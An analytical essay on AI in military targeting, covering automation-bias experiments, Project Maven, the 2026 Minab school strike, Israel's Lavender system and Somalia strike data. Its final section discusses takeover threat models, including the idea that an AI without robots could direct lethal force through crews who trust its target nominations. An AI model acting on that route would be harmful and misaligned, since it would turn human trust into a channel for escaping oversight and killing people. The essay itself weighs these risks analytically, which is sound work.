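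If their account is right, the crew made a real decision. They had the authority to overrule the machine and used it, and 290 people died as a result. A reviewer's freedom to disagree is valuable only if she disagrees in the right cases. A reviewer who is sceptical of the software will tend to approve fewer strikes when it proposes targets, but she may approve a mistaken strike when it indicates that an aircraft is civilian or that a building is on the no-strike list.

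The rejection rates reported from the aircraft experiments probably overstate how common aversion is. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, several times the rates at which they followed wrong advice. But the researchers counted a rejection whenever a participant did not switch after correct advice, and the totals again match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The figures therefore seem to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues also note that even when a person disagrees with the AI, she may keep her answer because she is confident in it, not because she distrusts the machine.

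Aversion can be hard to identify outside a laboratory, as Maven's first deployment to Somalia shows. Users there soon gave up on the software. Manson told Hendrix that the early algorithm processed each frame of video separately, so its boxes flickered on and off as it found an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked everything in view, which distracted the analysts. They were probably right to ignore such poor advice, so giving up on it wasn't clearly aversion. The Maven team then sent someone who knew how to analyse drone video to work beside them, and he persuaded them to try again and helped adjust the display. Eventually the algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. The analysts might have missed him if they had still been ignoring the software because of its first weeks.

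### What no study has measured

No published study seems to measure how reliably trained crews catch a real targeting system's errors during operations. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and its participants were cadets who took a median of 12 minutes to complete a survey. The researchers call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, mid-career officers and members of other services, who might do better or worse.

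Operational load combines a tighter time limit with other pressures. A participant in the aircraft experiments judged ten aircraft in one sitting, whereas a targeting officer may judge hundreds of nominations over a twelve-hour shift, tired, with his own side's troops under fire and a commander waiting. Some of these pressures would plausibly make him defer more to the system. But he would also know his area, talk to colleagues and sometimes learn what happened to the previous day's targets, which could make him a better judge than a cadet working from a diagram of a wing.

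The experiments also used advice that was wrong far more often than any army would tolerate. The robot in Holbrook's experiment was no more accurate than a coin toss, and half of the possible recommendations in the aircraft task were wrong. An operational system might be wrong in one case in ten, or one in 100. A dozen rounds of random advice cannot show how people behave after six months with a system that is nearly always right, which is when the research on accuracy suggests the worst lapses would occur.

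The experiments also do not test what psychologists call errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation gave no alert. Participants in the cadet study could revise an answer only after receiving advice, and Holbrook's robot commented on every image it was asked about. In a system like Maven, the lack of a box may influence analysts as much as a wrong box does, but these experiments cannot show how much.

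All of these studies examined individuals who were free to ignore the advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army could get the same bad results from unbiased reviewers if its standing procedures required them to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They suggest testing this with whole teams in a laboratory.

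## How institutional routine turns recommendations into strikes

An army can strike the wrong building even when every reviewer is attentive and unbiased. Each office in the targeting cycle checks its own part of the work and accepts the rest from the office before it. This routine is usually sensible, because an army could not fight if every office repeated all the earlier work, such as examining satellite images and interviewing informants. But a target may pass through five offices when only one of them has checked what the building actually is.

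Suppose a furniture company moved into the invented rocket warehouse last year and nobody updated the target folder. The lawyer considers whether an enemy rocket store is a lawful target, and it is. The weaponeer works out which bomb would destroy a building of that size. The specialist who estimates civilian harm counts the people living nearby but not the people inside, on the assumption that they work with rockets. The aircrew confirm that there is a warehouse at the coordinates. The army bombs the furniture company even though all of these people did their jobs correctly.

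Invented numbers can illustrate how much protection the army loses this way. Suppose that any of five offices would catch half of all wrong targets if it examined the identification afresh. If all five examined it independently, about 3 wrong targets in 100 would get past them. If only the first did, while the others checked the law, the weapon, the expected harm and the route, 50 would. In either case, the army could truthfully claim that five offices review every target. Real armies probably fall somewhere in between, since a lawyer checking the law may well notice swings in a courtyard that suggest the identification is wrong.

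When commanders set a fast tempo, officers find it harder to reopen a target, because raising a doubt delays every target behind it. Staff cuts can have the same effect more slowly. If software lets 20 people prepare a list that once took hundreds, a commander will be tempted to move the others elsewhere, and the 20 who remain can recheck only a sample. After some years, the people who knew how to do the work by hand will have left, so the army can't easily return to doing it that way. This staffing effect is more a prediction than a finding, since there seems to be no public evidence that US Central Command cut its targeting staff because of Maven.

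### The pace of the campaign against Iran

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. On 8 April the White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). These included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. The first-day total was roughly three times the 38-day average of about 340 targets a day.

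The tempo of the strikes alone doesn't show how closely anyone reviewed the targets, since staff had prepared many of them beforehand. If one officer had approved the first 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleeping, he would have had 86 seconds for each. Ten officers working in parallel would have had a little over 14 minutes per target. If the same ten had spread the work over ten eight-hour days before the war, they would have had 48 minutes. Any of these figures could be close to the truth.

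Long preparation does not guarantee review, because a record can sit in a database for ten years without anyone opening it. The rush seems to have done the most damage in the weeks before the war, when staff had to update old records. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that the demand for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for finalising targets (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, 2026).

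Citing a CNN report, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) says analysts could not refresh every record in time, so they started with mobile targets and those most dangerous to American forces. It adds that fixed sites went largely unverified. These priorities made sense for hitting launchers and protecting aircrews, because old coordinates are useless once a launcher has moved. A building stays in place, but its record can still become outdated if the building's use changes.

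### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds while children were in class. The school's land had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. The Corps' naval division was high on Central Command's list of targets.

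Airwars (2026) used dozens of sources to identify victims by name and recorded at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded. The investigative outlet Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers dead. The counts by outside groups are close to one another and probably more reliable.

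President Trump at first blamed Iran, and as late as 14 July he told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. But by 6 March, Stewart and Ali had reported for Reuters, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours what had happened.

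In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has kept it since, according to Egypt Independent. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* adds that draft bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. Outsiders therefore know of the findings mainly through anonymous officials, who may have seen only part of the evidence or may have careers to protect.

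In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and wrote that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target.

### Who could have stopped it

Intelligence analysts were the first people who could have caught the error. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and the base as part of one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A 2018 picture shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, so the people who later drew up the strike list did not see the note.

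It is unclear whether the analyst had any way to get the site off the list. Senator Tim Kaine's office (2026) asked Hegseth in July what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what procedures exist for reviewing the target afterwards. The answers would show whether someone failed to use an existing procedure or no procedure existed.

The Pentagon's target-development platform displayed warnings that the information in some Iranian records was years old and needed rechecking. According to Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian account of the CNN report, a senior officer had to approve any target with such a warning before staff could add it to the list. Senior commanders set the warnings aside. Two people familiar with the decision told CNN that the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

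These commanders had the clearest opportunity of anyone in the chain to prevent the strike, because they had both the authority to stop it and a reason to doubt the record. Their decision also weakens the account that Albergotti heard in the spring, in which reviewers had little reason to doubt the entry. But records for many of the targets were more than ten years old, so a commander would have seen the age warning repeatedly, mostly on sites that were still military. The warning indicated only that a record was old, so it could not alert him to children playing at the site.

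Staff then worked on the targets in Maven, which is used after the first intelligence inputs and before the later reviews. Assessing how proposed targets fit an operation's aims used to take staff hours, but much of that work had dropped to several minutes before this war. Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials told Bloomberg, though it isn't clear why. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

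The CNN and Bloomberg reports may describe two parts of the same failure. If commanders had already waived the age warning when staff opened the record in Maven, the staff may have seen a target without a warning and assumed that something or someone had checked it. No published account confirms this sequence, but it would be a very ordinary way for a doubt to get lost, because the officer who waives a warning knows he took a risk, while colleagues who handle the target later see only that it was approved.

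Much less is known about the lawyers and the launch crew. A lawyer who read that the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval facility would have had no legal reason to object. A ship's crew firing a Tomahawk cannot see the building, so they have even less chance than a pilot of noticing a playground.

The Pentagon also had specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose work includes mapping where civilians live and gather. None of them reviewed the Minab site. Central Command had cut its team from ten people to one, and commanders had also decided not to involve the specialists in planning and operations. Their review was optional, although it had become usual in recent years. At half an hour per target, one person would have needed more than 60 eight-hour days to review the first day's 1,000 targets, and the old team of ten would have needed just over six. The officials could not say whether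 a review would have raised questions about the school.

### The inspector general's review

On 13 May 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published an evaluation of the wider programme that these specialists belonged to. The Biden administration set out the programme in an August 2022 action plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to be finished by the end of September 2025. The plan followed a series of critical studies and an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians after a misidentification.

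The programme was already behind schedule before anyone proposed cutting it. Fourteen parts of the department told the evaluators they had trouble hiring and training qualified people, and the steering committee did not establish who was responsible for each action until December 2024. Even so, by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four.

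That month, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each sent Hegseth proposals to eliminate or sharply reduce the programme's main centre. As of April 2026 he had not announced a decision, but much of the work had stopped anyway. The steering committee had not met since December 2024, the Army had stopped paying for a shared database of civilian harm, and one regional or functional command had largely given up its staff for this work by March 2025. An official at another command did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change. By the end of the plan's final year, the department had not fully implemented any of the plan's objectives.

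One loss directly relevant to targets like Minab involves red teams, independent groups that challenge a plan's assumptions. They are among the few offices whose job is to re-examine what an earlier office has decided, and the action plan called for them partly to prevent mistaken identification of targets. The Army had revived a school for red teams, but Army officials told the evaluators that they had stopped funding the instructors.

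The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy did not agree that he needed a plan to ensure compliance. The Joint Staff disputed several findings, but the evaluators judged that it supplied no new evidence. Both recommendations remain unresolved.

Others have stated the conclusion more strongly. The Intercept (2026) described cuts so severe that the United States cannot adequately protect civilians. In a Just Security analysis, CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in conflict, treats the breach of law as established. CIVIC also questions the office's political independence after the administration dismissed the previous inspector general, but finds that many of the office's conclusions match its own earlier research. Political pressure would more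 likely have led the office to soften its criticism of the cuts than to exaggerate it.

The evaluation shows that a check can lapse without anyone formally abolishing it, since offices expected a cut and began to act as though it had already happened. The evaluation covers the whole programme, so it cannot show that more staff would have saved the school.

The loss of records also matters after a strike, because an army that can't establish whom it has hit will struggle to find out which of its target records are wrong. According to The Intercept, on the day the evaluation came out, the commander overseeing the war dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of certain strikes. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon had scrapped a database of civilian harm and was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

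### Fast software or an old file

One possible explanation of the Minab strike treats AI as the main cause. On this view, fast software removed the check that would have caught the error, partly by doing the work quickly and partly because people believed it was checking the records for them. If staff had spent hours on the list instead of minutes, one of them might have opened a recent picture and seen the soccer pitch. The officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg named overreliance on AI among the causes, together with poor information about the site, rushed planning and the cuts in civilian protection staff.

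The strike can also be explained with almost no reference to AI. Someone recorded the site as military years ago, nobody corrected the main database, and an ordinary bureaucracy in a hurry passed the record along. Klare notes that in March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and called it "human error in wartime". Sources who spoke to The Washington Post (2026) attributed it to a probable intelligence error on the target list, and two people quoted by Hürriyet Daily News blamed outdated intelligence. A staff using paper lists would have started from the same wrong entry, and commanders who waived a warning on a screen would probably have done the same with a printed warning.

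The second account better explains how the school became a possible target. There is no public evidence that a model misidentified the building as a base. Klare writes that the site was added to "an AI-generated target list", but Bloomberg later reported in more detail that an existing record, with its old classification, went into Maven along with other potential targets. Straight Arrow News describes MARS, one of the databases that held the old intelligence, as AI-powered, though nobody has reported that its AI introduced or preserved the error.

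AI may have more to do with why nobody removed the site. The March statements came within two weeks of the strike, while Bloomberg's sources had taken part in an investigation that was nearly complete, so their account deserves more weight, though not complete trust. An officer who waived a warning has some interest in blaming software. Other officials had an interest in clearing it, since the deputy secretary had ordered the department to make Maven a permanent programme only two days before the New York Times article.

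AI is known to have played a part only in that the site went through Maven and came out as a recommended target for the first day. It isn't publicly known whether an algorithm or a planner using the platform made that recommendation, or whether Claude ranked the site. The school might also have been hit without the software. Staff working more slowly might have prepared only 300 targets for the first day, but the Guard's navy was a high priority, so its compound in Minab could easily have been among them.

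Lack of time does not fully explain the missing check either. Suppose that comparing a record with a recent satellite picture takes ten minutes. Twenty analysts working in parallel could check 1,000 records in a little over eight hours, and 5,000 in just over five eight-hour days.

The check was feasible, but someone had to request it, and some of the people who might have done so seem to have thought Maven was already doing it.

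### What AI changes in an old routine

Armies passed wrong targets from office to office long before they had AI, and the Minab record was out of date several years before Central Command came to depend on Maven. Software changes how many targets pass through this routine, how fast they do so, and how widely a single mistake can spread.

Longer target lists contain more errors even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of an army's target records describe a place that has since become civilian. Two lists of 50 targets would contain about one such place between them, a list of 1,000 would contain about ten, and a list of 13,000 would contain about 130. An army could defend each list as 99 per cent accurate, but it would need far more people to find the errors on the longest one, and the Pentagon was reducing the staff who looked for them.

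The faster a campaign moves, the more targets it hits before anyone can learn from a mistake. On the first day, American forces hit about 42 targets an hour. If it took six hours to discover why a missile had hit a school and to warn everyone using the same records, forces striking at that pace would have hit about 250 more targets in the meantime. In a campaign of ten strikes a day, the same delay would allow two or three more. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, but there is no public account of whether anyone then paused strikes on other targets with old records.

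Software can also repeat one error across many targets. Ten tired analysts will make different mistakes, and a colleague may catch some of them. If a model classifies a walled yard with painted lines as a parade ground, it may do so for every school with such a yard, and a second reviewer using the same model will get the same answer. The error at Minab does not appear to have been of this kind, but it was similar in that the commanders' decision to accept old records applied to many targets, any of which could have changed in the same way.

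The same property can help correct errors. Once someone finds a shared error, software can search every record for it, which would take a human staff weeks. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This is an improvement if staff treat a flag as a reason to investigate. But if they take the lack of a flag as proof that a record is sound, they will repeat the assumption some of their colleagues made before Minab, though with somewhat better grounds.

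## Whether human policy or machine output decides what is struck

Some researchers think that those who warn about AI's influence blame the wrong party. People decide how high a score must be before a name goes on a list, who counts as a lawful target, and how many civilians may die in a strike. On this view, the software is a tool that commanders use to direct force.

Some of the harshest critics of Israel's campaign in Gaza trace the killing to human decisions. +972 Magazine followed its Lavender investigation with an article in which experts on AI and international law made this argument. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, called the technology problematic but said that how people used it also mattered, and that "those are human decisions". Brian Merchant, a technology reporter, said that AI gives armies a rationale for being more violent and more careless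 in pursuit of an agenda they already had. These critics have a practical reason to insist on human agency, since a commander who can say that the machine chose the target may escape blame.

Analysts who are more optimistic about military AI take a similar position. Kahn and colleagues attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted, and write that people often blame software for what is more accurately human error. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, argues that a deeply flawed process for selecting targets was at fault in the Minab strike, whether or not AI was part of it. But she thinks AI speeds up and magnifies the effects of bad data, and can do the same for an operator's tendency to see what he expects to see.

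Merchant and Crootof therefore do not rule out that software could make things worse. A stronger version of the objection would be that software makes no difference of its own, because policy has already settled everything important.

### What moving a threshold does

Suppose software scores 500,000 people, of whom 25,000 belong to an armed group (the numbers are invented). A commander starts with a strict threshold and later loosens it.

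| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Members among them | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| People wrongly flagged | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Share of the list that is wrong | 10% | 40% |
| Share of all members found | 36% | 72% |

The list triples and the number of members on it doubles, but the number of people wrongly flagged rises twelvefold. Of the 20,000 names that the looser threshold adds, 9,000 belong to members and 11,000 do not. An officer who measured a 10 per cent error rate on the strict list and still relied on it after the change would expect 3,000 mistakes on the new list, which contains 12,000.

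The software is identical in both columns, so the commander is responsible for the extra 11,000 mistakes. RUSI makes the same point about Israel's systems, where a high threshold would reduce the risk of killing misidentified civilians, while a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. It suggests that the choice of threshold is arguably where human involvement matters most.

The commander chose how many people to flag, but the scores determined which people they were. A random draw of 10,000 people would have included about 500 members, while the 10,000 people flagged by score included 9,000. A second model, equally accurate but trained on different phone records, might flag only 7,000 of the same people. Switching models would then expose 3,000 people to attack and spare 3,000 others without any change in policy.

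People can also influence which names are listed by changing what the software looks for. Elliott interprets the Israeli military's description of Lavender as supervised classification, in which people set parameters describing what interests them and the software finds matches. One of the intelligence officers, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said that the numbers depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". He could have meant either the score threshold or the definition of an operative. Lowering the threshold adds people who less closely resemble known operatives. Widening the definition to include police officers, as the officers said happened at times, changes the pattern the software matches, and a policeman could then score near the top of the list. Public accounts tend to conflate the two settings, although they require different remedies,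 since a stricter threshold would do little to protect a policeman with a high score.

The software can affect the policy as well. A commander with ten analysts and no software has no use for a threshold that produces 30,000 names, because nobody could compile the list. Once producing names takes almost no effort, he can lower the threshold whenever he wants more targets. TRT World's summary of the officers' testimony describes commanders who demanded a continuous stream of targets. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* quotes another officer as saying that "once you go automatic, target generation goes crazy". The commanders were still responsible for the decision, but they could hardly have made it without the software.

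### How many civilian deaths commanders would accept

Once someone is on the list, whether the army bombs his house depends partly on how many other people it is willing to kill with him. Two of the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said the army decided in the first weeks of the war that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative Lavender marked. They said it had authorised no civilian deaths in earlier assassinations of low-ranking militants. The army reportedly authorised more than 100 civilian deaths on several occasions to kill a battalion or brigade commander. TRT World adds that the limits fluctuated.

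Other sources give similar numbers. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told The Washington Post that the acceptable ratio in 2014 was one civilian for one high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, put it at about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member in the Gaza war, and The New York Times reported 20. Some soldiers may have spoken to more than one of these organisations, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, but a large increase since 2014 is still likely.

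The reported limits on civilian deaths can't have been the typical toll. If the army had killed 15 civilians for each of the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked at its peak, it would have killed 555,000 civilians. Gaza's health officials had counted 45,000 deaths by December 2024, civilians and fighters combined.

In its statement to The Guardian, the military said that its procedures require a separate assessment of each target and that it does not make these assessments "categorically". It said that it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive, that its legal policy did not change during the war, and that the clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided. It also rejected outright any claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

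The statement gives no figure for acceptable civilian deaths, and it is compatible with a ceiling for each rank. An officer could have been authorized to approve strikes expected to kill up to 15 civilians and still been required to weigh each strike separately. But if busy officers treated the ceiling as an allowance, the separate assessment would have been a formality. Records of the expected deaths for each approved strike would help show whether they did. Many approvals just below the limit, for targets of little importance, would suggest that they did.

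The ceiling and the score threshold also multiply each other's effects. In the invented example, suppose that the army could strike 5 per cent of the people on either list without expecting any civilian deaths, but 60 per cent if it accepted up to 15. With the strict threshold and no civilian deaths allowed, it could strike 500 people, about 50 of them wrongly flagged. With the looser threshold and the higher ceiling, it could strike 18,000, about 7,200 of them wrongly flagged. These figures assume that members and non-members are equally likely to live in crowded buildings. The two policy decisions would raise the number of mistaken targets 144-fold without any change to the software.

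Estimates of civilian deaths may depend on software. A soldier told The Washington Post that his unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Software estimated what share of a district's residents were still there by counting the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower. If the estimate was 25 per cent or less, a green light came on, and the building could go to a commander for a decision. Human Rights Watch describes an Israeli tool for monitoring evacuations that also relies on phone locations.

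Suppose the software finds 2,400 phones in a district that normally has 10,000 residents. It reports 24 per cent occupancy and shows a green light. But if a third of the people still there are children without phones or adults with flat batteries, 3,600 people remain and the true figure is 36 per cent. A district average also can't show that one building is full while its neighbours are empty. People chose the 25 per cent limit and a commander made the final decision, but the phone count determined which buildings reached him. The soldier said the military might otherwise have phoned people to check whether they were home, which would have been slower and more accurate. On that account, adopting the formula was a human decision, and many of the resulting errors came from the formula's output.

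### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's analysis of American strikes in Somalia, published in November 2026, is one of the few attempts to measure how civilian harm changed when an army introduced AI into targeting. He compared the two years before and after Maven reached Baledogle airbase in December 2017, a date he takes from Manson's book. Between those periods, Airwars' count of alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153, and its minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from roughly 1 in 7 to more than 1 in 5, according to Bot Mutiny's summary.

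The higher number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, since 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians at the earlier average per strike. The other 19 or so reflect more deaths per strike.

The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could be due to chance, because the numbers are small. About 9 of 64 strikes were harmful in the first period, and 31 or a few more of 153 were harmful in the second. If the risk per strike had not changed, a difference this large would still appear by chance about one time in four.

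Other things changed at about the same time. Before 2017, forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Trump administration loosened those rules for part of Somalia and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Private contractors also took on a larger role. Any of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the risk in each. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports a review of 884 American and coalition air operations in four countries, which links civilian casualties to the rules on who may authorise strikes and how much harm commanders may accept. But rules change together with wars and presidents, so that link doesn't prove cause either.

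Strikes were apparently rising quickly before Maven arrived. Airwars counted 19 strikes in 2016, according to The War Horse, a news organisation that covers the US military. If Airwars counted the same way in both sets of figures, about 45 of the 64 strikes before Maven took place in 2017. That would mean the annual number more than doubled without the software, then rose again to an average of about 77. Extending the earlier trend would predict much of the later increase, though a trend based on two years could easily have flattened out.

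Shabibi's second period begins when Maven arrived in Somalia, not when people began to rely on it. The special operators disconnected it for a time, and even after it started to help them, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus. The second period therefore includes time when Maven can't have contributed to any deaths, which would tend to hide any effect of the software, good or bad.

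The extent of civilian harm in Somalia is disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command, which runs American operations there, had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes and raids: a woman and a child killed by an American strike near the town of El Buur on 1 April 2018. The command's internal documents listed seven reports, from the first half of 2019 alone, of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The command's public count rose from none to two after Maven arrived, but that count is weak evidence of Maven's effect on civilian harm.

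The Pentagon investigated the El Buur strike and found that its forces had followed standard procedures, according to The Intercept. If they did, the procedures allowed the deaths, as we would expect if the human-policy objection is right. The strike happened after Maven's arrival, so it counts toward that period's total whether or not the software played a part.

Shabibi claims less than his headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, might suggest. He argues that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the Somali figures support him. If Maven had made strikes in Somalia much safer, and nothing else had changed, the share that harmed civilians should have fallen. Advocates have made strong claims that the technology protects civilians. Kraus reports that one Maven team member said the ten civilians killed in Kabul in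 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the programme. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians.

But other things did change, so the figures can't show whether Maven raised or reduced civilian harm. Looser rules alone might have led to civilian harm in one strike in three, and Maven might have held it to one in five. Or the rules alone might have left it at one in seven, and Maven's bad detections might have raised it to one in five.

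Comparing deaths per strike, a common correction for the rise in strikes, could leave out part of Maven's effect. The software was meant to find more targets and find them faster, and Kraus notes that more efficient targeting could lead decision-makers to pursue more strikes. If that happened in Somalia, some of the 35 deaths that came with the higher number of strikes would be an effect of AI.

### Separating the two influences

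Another invented example shows why it is hard to say how much of an increase in strikes is due to policy and how much to software. The table gives the number of strikes in a year under each combination of the two.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 50 | 70 |
| Loose rules | 150 | 400 |

Loosening the rules alone adds 100 strikes, and introducing the software alone adds 20. Doing both adds 350, so 230 of those strikes require both changes. Without the software, staff can't find as many targets as loose rules would let them strike, and strict rules prohibit striking most of the targets the software finds. Any division of the 230 between the two causes would be arbitrary.

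People who make the human-policy objection are right that the rules can matter far more than the software, and that humans remain responsible for how they use it. Someone who accepts a list that is 40 per cent wrong can't blame the model. But a commander may be fully to blame for a bombing campaign while a model's scores determine which families die in it. People who worry about machine outputs are right about that influence, and right that loose rules become more dangerous when targets are easy to generate. They are mistaken when they treat the length of a target list, or the number of dead, as a measurement of what the machine did.

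Shabibi's comparison for Somalia runs roughly from the top left of the table to the bottom right, because the rules and the software changed within a short time of each other. The months of 2017 when the looser rules were in force but Maven had not arrived could fill the bottom left. Airwars has enough data to count the strikes in those months separately, although there may be too few to say much about harm. The period when the special operators had disconnected Maven would also help, because they were working in the same place without the software. People who worked on the programme presumably know roughly when that was.

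For the period after that, investigators would need a record of each strike showing which rules applied, who approved it, whether Maven detected the target before anyone noticed it, and what happened to civilians. They could then compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules. The comparison could still mislead if crews used the software mostly for difficult cases, such as vehicles at night, which carry more risk anyway. Switching the software on and off on a fixed schedule would be fairer, but an army that could do this in an exercise might refuse to do it in a war.

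For Gaza, the useful records are Lavender's scores and the threshold and definition of an operative in force each day. Applying an earlier threshold to the same scores would show which names the looser policy added. To find out what the scores contributed, analysts who had not seen them could review a sample of the same files and list the people they would have nominated. Comparing their list with Lavender's would show whom the machine had exposed to attack or spared.

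Good records may not settle every case. Kahn and colleagues see the USS Vincennes incident as a crew rejecting a correct identification, while Crootof sees the opposite failure. She says that the Aegis system mislabelled the airliner with the icon of an Iranian fighter jet, and that the crew deferred to it despite contradictory data, such as the plane's size. Both accounts could be partly right if the system displayed a wrong label along with correct measurements. If so, the crew followed one machine output and ignored another, and an account that blames only the humans or only the machine would be incomplete.

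Most strikes never receive such an investigation, and the records are becoming less complete. The United States carried out at least 104 airstrikes in Somalia in the first eleven months of 2026, according to DeCamp (*US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, 2026). Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

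## Whether an AI could direct force through people instead of robots

If human crews already strike what software proposes, an AI might be able to direct force without any robots. Many people doubt that an AI could take power by force because they assume it would need its own soldiers or machines. AI systems have few machines and building more would take years, so on this view the danger is distant.

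### What the robots would be for

The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* applies the argument both to attacking people and to surviving without them. It argues that if an AI built ordinary robots, people would see them and attack before it had finished. It also argues that an AI that couldn't replace all humans would remain vulnerable, because it needs a constant supply of electricity. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* similarly argues that an AI undermines its own survival if it harms the people who maintain its hardware.

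Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, describes in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* what an AI would need to survive without people. It would need factories, mines, chip plants and robots, and could repair itself and keep growing its population without human labour, even if a plague killed everyone. Today's systems depend on people for all of this. A personal essay, *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, concludes that AI with a physical body is the line between human autonomy and total AI control.

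The argument that an AI would need people in order to survive is a good reason to doubt that it would soon kill everyone. But needing people wouldn't necessarily stop it from directing them, since kings ruled the farmers they depended on. The evidence from targeting is relevant to the other version of the argument, that an AI would need robots to attack, because armies already have weapons and people to fire them.

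### The reply that people can supply the force

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from advanced AI, answered the robot argument in a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argues that AIs without bodies could recruit human allies, earn money and operate military equipment remotely. He compares them to a vast population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He estimates that if AI with roughly human abilities arrived around 2036, the computing power used to create it could run several hundred million copies for about a year.

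Karnofsky assumes in the essay that AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, and says he is leaving the question of why they would for later. His argument is therefore about what such AIs could achieve, and gives no reason to think that any current system has this goal.

Directing force through an army would be simpler for an AI than recruiting allies, whom it would have to win over and who might go to the police instead. Accepting sound target nominations from Maven is already an analyst's job, so the AI wouldn't need to persuade her. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight Columbia, 2025) predicts that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if that is right, it gives little protection here, because an officer who approves a wrong target from a system she trusts doesn't think she is acting against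 her interests.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts a similar sequence in the economy. AI would direct human workers before it ran fully automated factories, because directing people requires AI to improve only at cognitive work.

The evidence from Maven and Lavender shows that an AI's outputs can affect whom an army kills, even if the AI has no robots of its own. But directing a strike is far from taking power, since an army that bombs the wrong warehouse still answers to its government, and there is no evidence from either system that an AI could turn its influence over strikes into control.

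*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that the human crews matter. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, even if no AI seeks power. One safeguard it expects to weaken is the human staff of the security forces. Even a totalitarian state needs people in its police and army, so it can't antagonise them too much, and they can refuse orders. If robots took over those jobs, the state would lose both restraints.

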